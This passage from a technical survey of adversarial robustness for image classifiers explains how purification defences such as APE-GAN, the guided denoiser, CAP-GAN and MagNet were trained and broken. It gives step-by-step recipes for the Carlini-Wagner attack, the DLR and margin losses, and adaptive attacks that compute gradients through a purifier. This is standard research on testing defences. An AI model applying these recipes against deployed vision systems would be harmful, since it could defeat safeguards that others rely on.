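can change the outcome. Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is about 0.32. The attacker's knowledge doesn't matter. But ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of one to remove the Gaussian noise, and trained it on two losses:

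$$L_{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(x+\delta) - x \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad L_{stab} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[-\log f(G(x+\delta))_{c(x)}\big]$$

$L_{MSE}$ is a pixel loss. The stability loss $L_{stab}$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the denoised image the same class $c(x)$ that it gave the clean image.

On CIFAR-10, training on the stability loss led to higher certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues trained on the pixel loss first and then fine-tuned on the stability loss, which beat the pixel loss alone in every case. The pixel loss did better on CIFAR-10 for small guarantees at one noise level, when they had to train with substitutes for the defended classifier. The stability-trained denoisers also left strange artefacts in their images, much as Liao and colleagues found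 with the logit version. Using the true label instead of the classifier's own answer made little difference.

This is good evidence that the loss itself matters, with two reservations. First, training on CIFAR-10 ran for 600 passes through the data with the stability loss but only 90 with the pixel loss. Second, the guarantees cover only small perturbations. The best denoiser raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7% to 56% at an L2 size of 0.25, but a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 limit usually allowed on such an image has an L2 size of about 1.7. At 1.5, certified accuracy had fallen to 13%.

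### Features from a separate network

Naseer and colleagues, whose GAN purifier failed to train without its feature loss, took the features from a network other than the classifier they were defending. They used VGG, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept its weights fixed. With $F$ for the responses of one of its middle layers, the feature loss is the mean absolute difference

$$L_{feat} = \Delta\big(F(x), F(G(x'))\big)$$

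and the whole training loss is

$$L = 0.005\, L_{adv} + 0.01\, L_{img} + L_{feat}$$

where $L_{adv}$ is the relativistic discriminator term and $L_{img}$ an L2 pixel loss.

The training attack uses the same distance. For each clean image, it adds a little random noise, then searches within the limit for the $x'$ that moves VGG's responses furthest. The purifier then learns to move those responses back. Neither step needs labels, so no label can leak, and Naseer and colleagues could train on 25,000 unlabelled photographs. They also left out any direct connection from input to output, which the U-Net of Liao and colleagues has, on the grounds that it could carry the perturbation through to the output.

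They tested the purifier on ImageNet pictures with attacks computed on four other classifiers at once. Plain FGSM at 16/255 succeeded on 3.7% of images with their purifier, 4.9% with the guided denoiser and 32.0% with APE-GAN. A stronger attack, which varies the image at each step so that the result carries over to other networks, succeeded on 31.9% with their purifier, 82.6% with the guided denoiser and 74.5% with APE-GAN. Both attacks are oblivious. The guided denoiser's resistance depended heavily on which oblivious attack was used, and under the stronger one it did worse than APE-GAN, which has no feature loss.

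Naseer and colleagues also ran a grey-box test, using BPDA on two different copies of the purifier. The attack succeeded on 16.1% and 18.8% of images, compared with 17.8% for the equivalent attack that did not account for the purifier. Either knowing about the purifier helps an attacker little, or this attack used that knowledge poorly.

Their appendix also reports a test in which the attacker has access to the purifier itself. With random noise added to each input before purification, the system kept 63.0% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 55.7% for a classifier from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that cleans up features inside the network and is trained on attacked images. But the attack was mild. It took ten steps, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class and used approximate gradients, and the appendix doesn't mention averaging over the random noise.

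*NCIS* (2021), a paper on purification by smoothing, found that this purifier gave less robustness than the original paper had reported, and suggested that its training loss may not carry over to other types of attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put a reduced version of the purifier in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers already made robust by training that included attacked images, then ran PGD at 8/255 on purifier and classifier together. One such classifier kept 43.29% accuracy with no purifier, 27.35% with APE-GAN, 13.71% with the purifier from Naseer and colleagues, and 7.86% with the guided denoiser.

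All three purifiers made the system easier to attack, and the two with a feature or logit loss did the most harm. I wouldn't read much into their order, because on another robust classifier, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 16% and 19% with all three, compared with 44.10% for the classifier alone. APE-GAN's lead under PGD may only mean that PGD had trouble with APE-GAN's gradients. Purifiers can make the system easier to attack because an attacker with access to the purifier can use it to enlarge the perturbation. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the attacked images had an average L1 distance of 7.51 from the clean ones, and purification increased it to 18.68.

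APE-GAN and the guided denoiser fail partly because their training images come from attacks on the classifier alone. Even a perfect logit loss on these images doesn't measure how the purifier handles inputs that exploit it. Zhou and colleagues retrained both defences with their original losses on attacks computed through the purifier. Accuracy under adaptive attack rose but stayed below that of the classifier without a purifier.

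Zhou and colleagues then trained their own purifier on such attacks, with a pixel loss, a feature loss and a class-label loss. Removing either the feature loss or the class-label loss clearly reduced robustness, while removing the pixel loss mainly made the purifier less useful in front of other classifiers. With all three losses, accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.25%, slightly below the 44.10% of the robust classifier on its own. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) also found that its defence was significantly weaker without its feature loss.

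### CAP-GAN

Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *CAP-GAN*, tried to get the benefits of image losses and response losses together. Their purifier learns alongside a second generator that does the reverse job and turns clean images into attacked ones. The total loss is

$$L_{CAP} = 0.7\, L_{pixel} + 0.3\, L_{feature}$$

Their $L_{pixel}$ contains a discriminator term, an identity loss and a cycle loss. The identity loss is the L1 difference between a clean image and the purifier's output for that image. The cycle loss is the L1 difference between an image and its reconstruction after passing through both generators. No term compares the purified image with its clean original pixel by pixel.

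That comparison happens only in $L_{feature}$, through what Kang and colleagues call the semantic loss. For an attacked image and its clean original, it is

$$T^2 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z(x), T),\; p(Z(G(x')), T)\big) $$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $p(z,T)$ is the softmax of $z/T$. The temperature $T$, here 10, flattens the distribution. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 41%, 34% and 25%, so the loss depends on all the classes and not just the most likely one. The other part of $L_{feature}$ trains an attention module, which is meant to direct the purifier to the regions that differ most between clean and attacked images.

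Kang and colleagues trained a purifier on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with FGSM, then removed parts of the loss. In their results below, the transfer attack is a 20-step variant of FGSM computed on a substitute for the classifier. The BPDA attack computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Both attacks limit the perturbation to 8/255.

| Training loss | Clean | Transfer attack | BPDA |
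|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{pixel}$ only | 90.5% | 57.03% | 0.34% |
| $L_{pixel}$ and attention | 88.0% | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| $L_{pixel}$ and semantic loss | 83.53% | 78.79% | 38.71% |
| Everything except cycle training | 82.39% | 78.58% | 58.18% |
| Full CAP-GAN | 85.62% | 81.96% | 78.27% |

The semantic loss accounts for most of the improvement under the transfer attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by seven points. Attention without the semantic loss made results worse. Accuracy under BPDA rose far more, from 0.34% to 78.27%, but this may have little to do with robustness. This version of BPDA works well only if the purifier behaves much like a network that returns its input. A purifier trained on image losses comes close to behaving this way, but one trained on the classifier's responses doesn't have to. Kang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. When they raised the weight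 of $L_{pixel}$ from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy under BPDA fell from 82.71% to 63.19%, while accuracy under the transfer attacks hardly changed.

They also computed exact gradients through purifier and classifier together. The table compares 40-step attacks on three purifiers, all of which they trained themselves.

| Purifier | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA | PGD through purifier and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
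| APE-GAN | 55.32% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Guided denoiser | 84.77% | 71.78% | 0.01% |
| CAP-GAN | 83.93% | 78.27% | 6.58% |

Against the oblivious attack, the guided denoiser was 29 points better than APE-GAN, but the difference disappeared when the attack used exact gradients. CAP-GAN resisted a little longer, but more attack steps would probably push its accuracy below 6.58%, since it was still 25.17% after seven steps and kept falling. Over the same range of steps, the accuracy of a classifier trained on attacked images, with no purifier, fell only from 48.09% to 45.22%.

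Kang and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 1,000 steps and an L2 measure of distortion. CAP-GAN classified 84.9% of the resulting images correctly, almost matching its accuracy on clean images. They computed the attack on the classifier alone and did not repeat it through the purifier.

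## The Carlini-Wagner attack and its loss

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, which never failed to find an adversarial example in the paper's experiments. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, so even a weak purifier can often undo it if the attacker left the purifier out. CAP-GAN's 84.9% accuracy under the attack may therefore be less impressive than the attack's reputation suggests.

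### The L2 attack step by step

The attacker picks a target class $t$ and wants the image $x'$ closest to $x$ that the classifier puts in that class. Gradient methods can't work with the class label directly, because it jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a loss on the logits:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum finds the target's strongest rival, and the difference is the margin by which that rival leads. With the confidence $\kappa$ at its usual value of 0, the loss is positive while the attack is failing and zero once the target has caught up. The attacker then minimises

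$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

in five steps:

1. Write each pixel value as $x'_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change $w_i$ freely. Clipping the values after each step would disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
2. Fix a value of $c$ and minimise the sum over $w$ with Adam, a common form of gradient descent.
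3. Raise $c$ if the attack failed and lower it if it succeeded, then repeat. This binary search looks for the smallest $c$ that works. In their tests of different losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each.
4. Round the result to whole colour levels, as an image file requires. If this spoils the attack, try changing single values by a level.
5. Choose a larger $\kappa$ from the start if the image has to fool a different model as well.

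The same paper has versions of the attack for two other measures of distortion, L0 and L-infinity. In the L0 version, which counts the changed pixels, the attacker runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributes least, and repeats until the attack fails. The L-infinity version replaces the squared distance with a penalty on changes larger than a threshold $\tau$, and lowers $\tau$ by 10% whenever every change is below it. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the search then alternates between two pixels.

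### An example with three logits

The earlier image has logits of 5, 3 and 0, and here the second class is the target. We assume that each unit of L2 distance $d$ moved in the most damaging direction lowers the first logit by 2 and raises the second by 2.

| Distance $d$ | Logits | Margin | Loss with $\kappa = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4.5, 3.5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
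| 1 | 3, 5, 0 | −2 | 0 |

The attacker minimises $d^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4d,\, 0)$. Before the margin reaches zero, the slope of this sum is $2d - 4c$, so the search settles at $d = 2c$. With $c = 0.1$, it stops at a distance of 0.2, where the correct class still leads by 1.2. The search needs $c$ to be at least 0.25 to reach the boundary.

Beyond 0.5 the loss is zero for any value of $c$. Only the squared distance still has a slope, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search ends at the boundary.

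In this linear example, a larger $c$ would end at the same point. In a real network, it makes the first steps lower the margin term with little effect from the distance term, so the attack often ends at an image farther from the original. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations.

With $\kappa = 2$, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 2. This happens at $d = 1$, twice the distance, where the target class has a probability of 88%.

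### Why the attacker's loss matters

FGSM and PGD usually raise the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes and a logit gap of $g$ in favour of the correct one, the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, and the size of its slope is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}} = 1 - p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. At a gap of 2 the slope is 0.12. At a gap of 30 it is about $10^{-13}$. The margin is the gap itself, so its slope is 1 in both cases. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the same factor $1 - p_y$ for any number of classes.

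PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient need not stop it, but rounding can. Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, which can't distinguish $1 - 10^{-13}$ from 1, and at still larger gaps between logits the entire gradient can round to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD work much better, even though it doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions.

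*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a similar effect on another defence. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with the cross-entropy loss and on more than 32% with the margin loss.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in their attack. The results below are for MNIST with the tanh substitution and a random target class. $F$ stands for the softmax probabilities, and softplus is a smooth version of $\max(\cdot, 0)$.

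| Loss | Mean L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
| Margin between probabilities, $\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t$, cut off at 0 | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same margin with softplus | 3.47 | 44% |
| $0.5 - F_t$, cut off at 0 | 4.03 | 55% |
| A logarithm of the target probability, shifted and rescaled | 3.58 | 100% |
| Margin between logits, cut off at 0 | 3.47 | 100% |
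| The same margin with softplus | 3.53 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, which favours the losses that failed on about half the images, presumably the harder ones to attack. Among the four losses that always succeeded, the logit margin needed the least distortion and the cross-entropy the most.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that no single $c$ suits a loss whose gradient changes greatly during the search. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is about a million times too large at the end. The explanation fits the losses based on plain probabilities well, but it fits the cross-entropy less well, because the slope in a targeted attack is $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start.

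### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack to test defensive distillation, which was then one of the most promising defences. Defensive distillation trains a network with a softmax at a high temperature $T$, typically 100, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature. The second network then runs at a temperature of 1. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

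Training divides the logits by $T$, so the second network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, the softmax then gives the top class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities and the gradient often round to zero. Attacks that relied on the softmax output could therefore no longer find adversarial examples, even though they still existed.

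In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner scaled the softmax inputs back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The new attack doesn't need the scaling, because it never uses the softmax. All three of its versions succeeded on every image.

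For random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the defence added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distortion nearly doubled, but 0.60 spread evenly over an image is still less than three colour levels per value. Distillation temperature, varied between 1 and 100, had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example, although the earlier attack's success rate had fallen from 91% to 0.5% over the same range.

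Dividing a distilled network's logits by $T$ should have restored the gradients that FGSM uses, but FGSM still failed when Carlini and Wagner tried this, and the failure remained unexplained.

### What a success rate of 100% means

PGD measures the share of images that can be misclassified within a fixed perturbation budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack measures how far each image must be moved to be misclassified. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, and point out that a success rate from one can't be compared directly with a median distance from the other.

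Robust accuracy at a limit $\epsilon$ can be calculated from the individual distances. If $d(x)$ is the distance found for image $x$, robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right when clean and for which $d(x) > \epsilon$. For example, if four correctly classified images have distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5, the attack's success rate is 100% and the mean distortion is 0.675. Robust accuracy is 50% at a limit of 0.5 and 25% at a limit of 1, but these two figures can't be calculated from the mean.

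An attacker with no limit on distortion can replace the image with a different picture, so a competent attack should succeed almost every time, however good the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting distortion rather than success rates for unbounded attacks. In *EAD* (2017), three attacks all succeeded on 100% of images and differed only in which kind of distortion each kept lowest.

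Carlini and Wagner give another example in their paper on MagNet, where they also test a defence that trains the classifier on noisy images and caps its internal responses. The attack always succeeded, with and without the defence, but the defence raised the mean L2 distortion from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10. This slight improvement is not visible from the success rate alone.

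These distances are upper bounds, because the search may miss a closer adversarial example. Different implementations of the same attack can also give significantly different results, as Cinà and colleagues found when they tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks.

### Images just past the decision boundary

In the example with three logits, an attack with $\kappa = 0$ stops just past the boundary, say at a distance of 0.501. A purifier that removes 1% of the perturbation brings the image back to 0.496, and the classifier labels it correctly again. PGD with an L2 limit of 1 would reach a distance of 1, so a purifier would have to remove more than half of the perturbation.

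Even saving the image can affect whether the attack succeeds, because saving rounds each value to a whole colour level. A distortion of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 is about 1.5 levels per value if spread evenly, and rounding can change a value by up to half a level. Carlini and Wagner needed the fourth step of their attack to deal with this rounding.

Croce and Hein had the same problem with FAB, another minimum-norm attack. They left FAB out of their tests of randomised defences because it returns images on or very near the boundary, where a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the attack.

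A high score against Carlini-Wagner images computed on the bare classifier is therefore weak evidence that a purifier works, unless $\kappa$ was large. This applies to the CAP-GAN result and to APE-GAN's on CIFAR-10. Almost any change to the image might have produced part of the improvement.

Raising $\kappa$ makes the test harder. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on different halves of the training data and attacked one to fool the other. The share of attacks that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at a $\kappa$ of about 20. Transfer from an ordinary model to a distilled one required a $\kappa$ of 40. They recommend that designers of any defence run this test as well as attacking the defended system directly. No single value of $\kappa$ suits every model, because $\kappa$ is a difference between logits and some networks have much larger logits than others.

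### AutoAttack and its losses

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the test behind many of the purifier results above, because researchers kept choosing attack settings that made their own defences look good. It has no settings to choose. It counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, where APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- APGD on a margin-type loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
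- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes

The margin-type loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For a correct class $y$, with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the largest and third-largest logits, its untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is again the margin. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give a loss of $-2/5 = -0.4$, and multiplying them all by 100 gives the same loss, so enlarging a network's logits, as distillation does, can't mask the gradient. The plain margin does change with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The targeted form that AutoAttack uses has the target's logit in the numerator and a slightly different denominator.

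On 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain margin and 48.53% with DLR. The gap was much larger on some models. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy and 0% under DLR; its designers had reported 31.4%. On individual models, the plain margin was at most 21 points weaker than DLR and at most 5 points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained for L2 robustness.

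AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 non-random models, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. But it attacks only the function the tester gives it. In the main DISCO test, that function was the classifier without the purifier, and changing the attack's loss can't correct for that omission.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AutoAttack was the de facto standard, according to Yu and colleagues, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had become secondary. Yu and colleagues still use the Carlini-Wagner loss as a baseline. Their own loss is the cross-entropy computed on rescaled logits. They divide the logits by the current gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant, and multiply them by a factor chosen to minimise rounding error. With a factor of 1, a gap of 30 becomes a gap of 1, and the gradient no longer vanishes. On MNIST,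 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their loss produced stronger attacks than the cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses the original attack as Carlini and Wagner intended, with $\kappa = 0$, nine rounds of binary search and 1,000 steps per round, and reports mean L2 distortion. The paper tests a training method that limits how much a small change to the image can alter a network's internal responses. For classifiers that compare images with learned examples of each class, the method raised the distortion from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but left it at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the method had seemed to help on CIFAR-10 too, so the distortion results gave information that the PGD results did not.

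Other papers use the name more loosely. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) lists "CW" accuracy at limits of 4/255 and 8/255, which suggests a PGD-style attack using the margin loss rather than a search for the smallest perturbation. In one test at 4/255, a classifier kept 2.6% accuracy under PGD and 1.4% under CW. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports the L2 attack's success rate on a medical-imaging network before and after training on attacked images. If the attack had no distortion limit, a lower success rate shows only that the search failed more often.

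Minimum distortion has stayed in use as a measure more than the attack has. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines newer minimum-norm attacks and plots robust accuracy at every perturbation limit. At limits other than the usual one, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in AutoAttack's L2 ranking. For L2 perturbations, the combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on 12 of 13 held-out models, using 4,000 passes through the network per image. It doesn't include the Carlini-Wagner attack, perhaps partly because nine rounds of 1,000 steps take about 18,000 passes.

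The purifier paper *PurSAMERE* (2026) still includes a test in which the attack is computed on the classifier alone, and it lists Carlini-Wagner as one attack that can be used. It also includes BPDA attacks that take the purifier into account.

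## Attacks through generators that can be differentiated

An image-to-image purifier is a neural network, so an attacker who has its weights can compute gradients through it just as through the classifier. To aim their attack at APE-GAN, Carlini and Wagner changed only the attacker's loss. They replaced the logits of the attacked image, $Z(x')$, with the logits of its purified version, $Z(G(x'))$:

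$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(G(x'))_i - Z(G(x'))_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The attacker still minimises $\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$ and searches for the best $c$. The distance is between the original image and the one the attacker submits, so it doesn't matter what the purified image looks like.

### What the chain rule adds

The new loss needs a new gradient, which the chain rule supplies. Write $u = G(x')$ for the purified image. Then

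$$\nabla_{x'}\, \ell = J_G(x')^\top\, \nabla_u\, \ell$$

The last factor is the gradient an attacker would use against the classifier alone, computed at the purified image. The Jacobian $J_G$ lists how much each output value of the purifier changes with each input value. It has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker doesn't have to write them out, because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, multiplies by the Jacobian one layer at a time. Each step of the attack therefore needs only one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass through the purifier.

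Suppose, for example, that the correct class leads by $2 - 4a - 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how far the image moves in two perpendicular directions. The lead falls fastest when the attacker moves in the ratio 4 to 3, and it reaches zero at a distance of $2/5 = 0.4$, where $a = 0.32$ and $b = 0.24$. Now add a purifier that removes 90% of any movement in the first direction and none in the second. It reduces $a$ to 0.032 and leaves $b$ at 0.24, so the correct class leads again, by 1.15, and the purifier seems to work against an oblivious attack.

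The chain rule multiplies the first entry of the gradient by 0.1, which changes $(4, 3)$ to $(0.4, 3)$. The attacker now moves almost entirely in the second direction and reaches the boundary at a distance of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.66$$

The purifier raised the distortion needed for a successful attack by 65%, but adversarial examples still exist. When a purifier is trained on attacks against the bare classifier, its training mainly covers the directions those attacks tend to use, and the attacker can look for others.

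### APE-GAN under both attacks

Both Shen et al. and Carlini and Wagner used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on APE-GAN. The first three columns below come from the oblivious test and the last two from the attack through the purifier.

| Dataset | Error without purifier | Error after APE-GAN | Success through APE-GAN | Mean L2 distortion, without and with APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 2.04 and 2.17 |
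| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 30.5% | 100% | 0.43 and 0.72 |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 26.1% | not tested | not tested |

Shen and colleagues set the confidence $\kappa$ to 0, which makes attacked images fragile. They also stored the images as floating-point numbers, because rounding the values to 256 levels "seriously degrades the quality".

The L0 version of the attack was harder to undo, with error rates of 27.0% on MNIST and 46.9% on CIFAR-10 after purification. This may be because it changes a few pixels by large amounts, whereas APE-GAN trained on FGSM images, which have small changes everywhere.

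Carlini and Wagner were working on MagNet when they noticed that APE-GAN was a similar defence and decided to test it too. They used the code that Shen and colleagues had published with an invitation to break the defence. They attacked the first 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

Distortion is the better measure for an unlimited attack, and APE-GAN raised it by 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. If spread evenly over the image, the CIFAR-10 distortion rose from about two colour levels per value to just over three, still well below the eight that the usual limit allows. An untargeted attack would usually need less distortion.

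### Why the purified images got worse

To find out why APE-GAN failed, Carlini and Wagner measured how far the attacked images were from the originals before and after purification. The average distance rose from 4.3 to 5.8, so the generator had made the perturbation about a third larger. Faint lines in the attacked images also became more pronounced. These averages can't be on the same basis as the distortions of 2.17 and 0.72 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but the relative increase from 4.3 to 5.8 is still informative.

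Distance alone doesn't explain the wrong answers. The logit version of the guided denoiser also produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked ones, yet the classifier got most of these denoised images right. Nobody had chosen the inputs in that test to exploit the denoiser, whereas the attack on APE-GAN adjusted $x'$ until the generator's errors pushed the logits towards the target class.

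### MagNet and the attacker's 32 auto-encoders

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) makes the attacker's task harder because the attacker doesn't know the purifier's weights. It uses auto-encoders trained with squared error on clean images only. One auto-encoder, called the reformer, is the purifier. Others serve as detectors, which reject an image if the auto-encoder changes it too much. On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities before and after an auto-encoder processes the image.

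The system made the right decision on more than 99% of MNIST images for nine out of ten oblivious attacks, with rejecting an attack counted as right. Meng and Chen also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer itself, and every resulting image fooled it. They concluded that defending against an attacker with full knowledge was very difficult, and tried to defend against a grey-box attacker instead.

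Their idea came from cryptography, where the method can be public as long as the key is secret. They trained several auto-encoders together and had the system pick one at random. To make the auto-encoders differ, they subtracted a diversity term from the training loss:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, A_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(A_i(x),\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j(x)\Big)$$

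Here $A_i$ is the $i$-th auto-encoder and MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum rewards accurate copies of the input, and the second rewards outputs that differ from the group's average. In Meng and Chen's test, accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images rose from 0% to 80% when the auto-encoder was chosen at random, so that the attacker no longer knew which one was in use.

Carlini and Wagner kept to the grey-box rules. They trained 32 auto-encoders of their own, separate from the 16 in the defender's system, and looked for images that would get past all of them at once:

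$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \sum_j m\big(R_j(x')\big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\big)$$

$R_j$ is one of the attacker's reformers, and $m$ is the original Carlini-Wagner loss on the classifier's logits, including the confidence $\kappa$. The first sum adds this loss over all the reformers. $D_j$ is the score that a detector gives the image, and $\tau_j$ is the threshold above which it rejects the image, so the second sum is zero once every detector accepts. A binary search sets $c$ and $d$ together.

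Carlini and Wagner did not know the defender's weights, but two of their choices gave the attack room for error. They set $\kappa$ to 1, which requires the target class to lead by a small margin. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Success | Mean L2 distortion without MagNet | Mean L2 distortion with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
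| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Auto-encoders with the same kind of training were so similar that an image which fooled 32 of them usually fooled one the attacker had never seen. This weakens Meng and Chen's argument that an attacker would have to fool every auto-encoder in the defender's collection, and that this would get harder as the collection grew. A secret cryptographic key gives much better protection, because knowing 32 other keys doesn't help an attacker guess it.

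MagNet raised the distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner summarise the increase for all the defences in their paper as roughly 30%, though the figures range from 6% to 67%. They didn't tune the number of auto-encoders, $\kappa$ or the detector thresholds, and expected tuning them to reduce the distortion further.

MagNet is vulnerable even to some oblivious attacks, which ignore the defence. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that it resists oblivious Carlini-Wagner L2 images, including those made with high confidence. But when they attacked the undefended classifier using L1 distortion, the sum of the absolute changes, the resulting images easily got past MagNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

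### The guided denoiser at a quarter of the limit

The guided denoiser is a stronger test of whether a better training loss helps, because its loss compares the classifier's responses instead of pixels. The denoiser is deterministic, and every layer is differentiable. Athalye and Carlini used the designers' released code and weights and ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with cross-entropy as the attack loss. With perturbations limited to 4/255 on ImageNet images, accuracy fell to 0%, and a targeted version of the attack produced the chosen class every time.

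That limit is a quarter of the largest Liao and colleagues had used. In their oblivious test at 4/255, the logit version had kept 75.2% accuracy against attacks on the known classifiers.

The logit loss and the attacker's loss both depend on the logits after purification. But training lowers the average logit error over a fixed set of images, while the attacker searches all the images within the perturbation limit for one where the error is large and favours the wrong class. Measuring the error in logits instead of pixels doesn't add such images to the training set.

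The same note from Athalye and Carlini covers Pixel Deflection, a defence that randomly replaces pixels with their neighbours and then denoises the result. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so they had to use BPDA, which they had not needed for the guided denoiser. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and the targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time.

### A purifier that its designers broke themselves

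One group of defenders reran the attack on their own purifier and published the result. Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, put an auto-encoder that they called a defense learning network in front of a classifier. Its training loss adds an image loss and a class-label loss with equal weight:

$$\lVert x - G(x') \rVert_2 - \log f(G(x'))_y$$

They trained it on MNIST, with both clean images and images from a single attack, and tested it in two ways:

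| Attack used in training and testing | Accuracy on attacks made for the bare classifier | Accuracy when the attack runs on purifier and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.5% | 13.75% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.42% | 0.14% |

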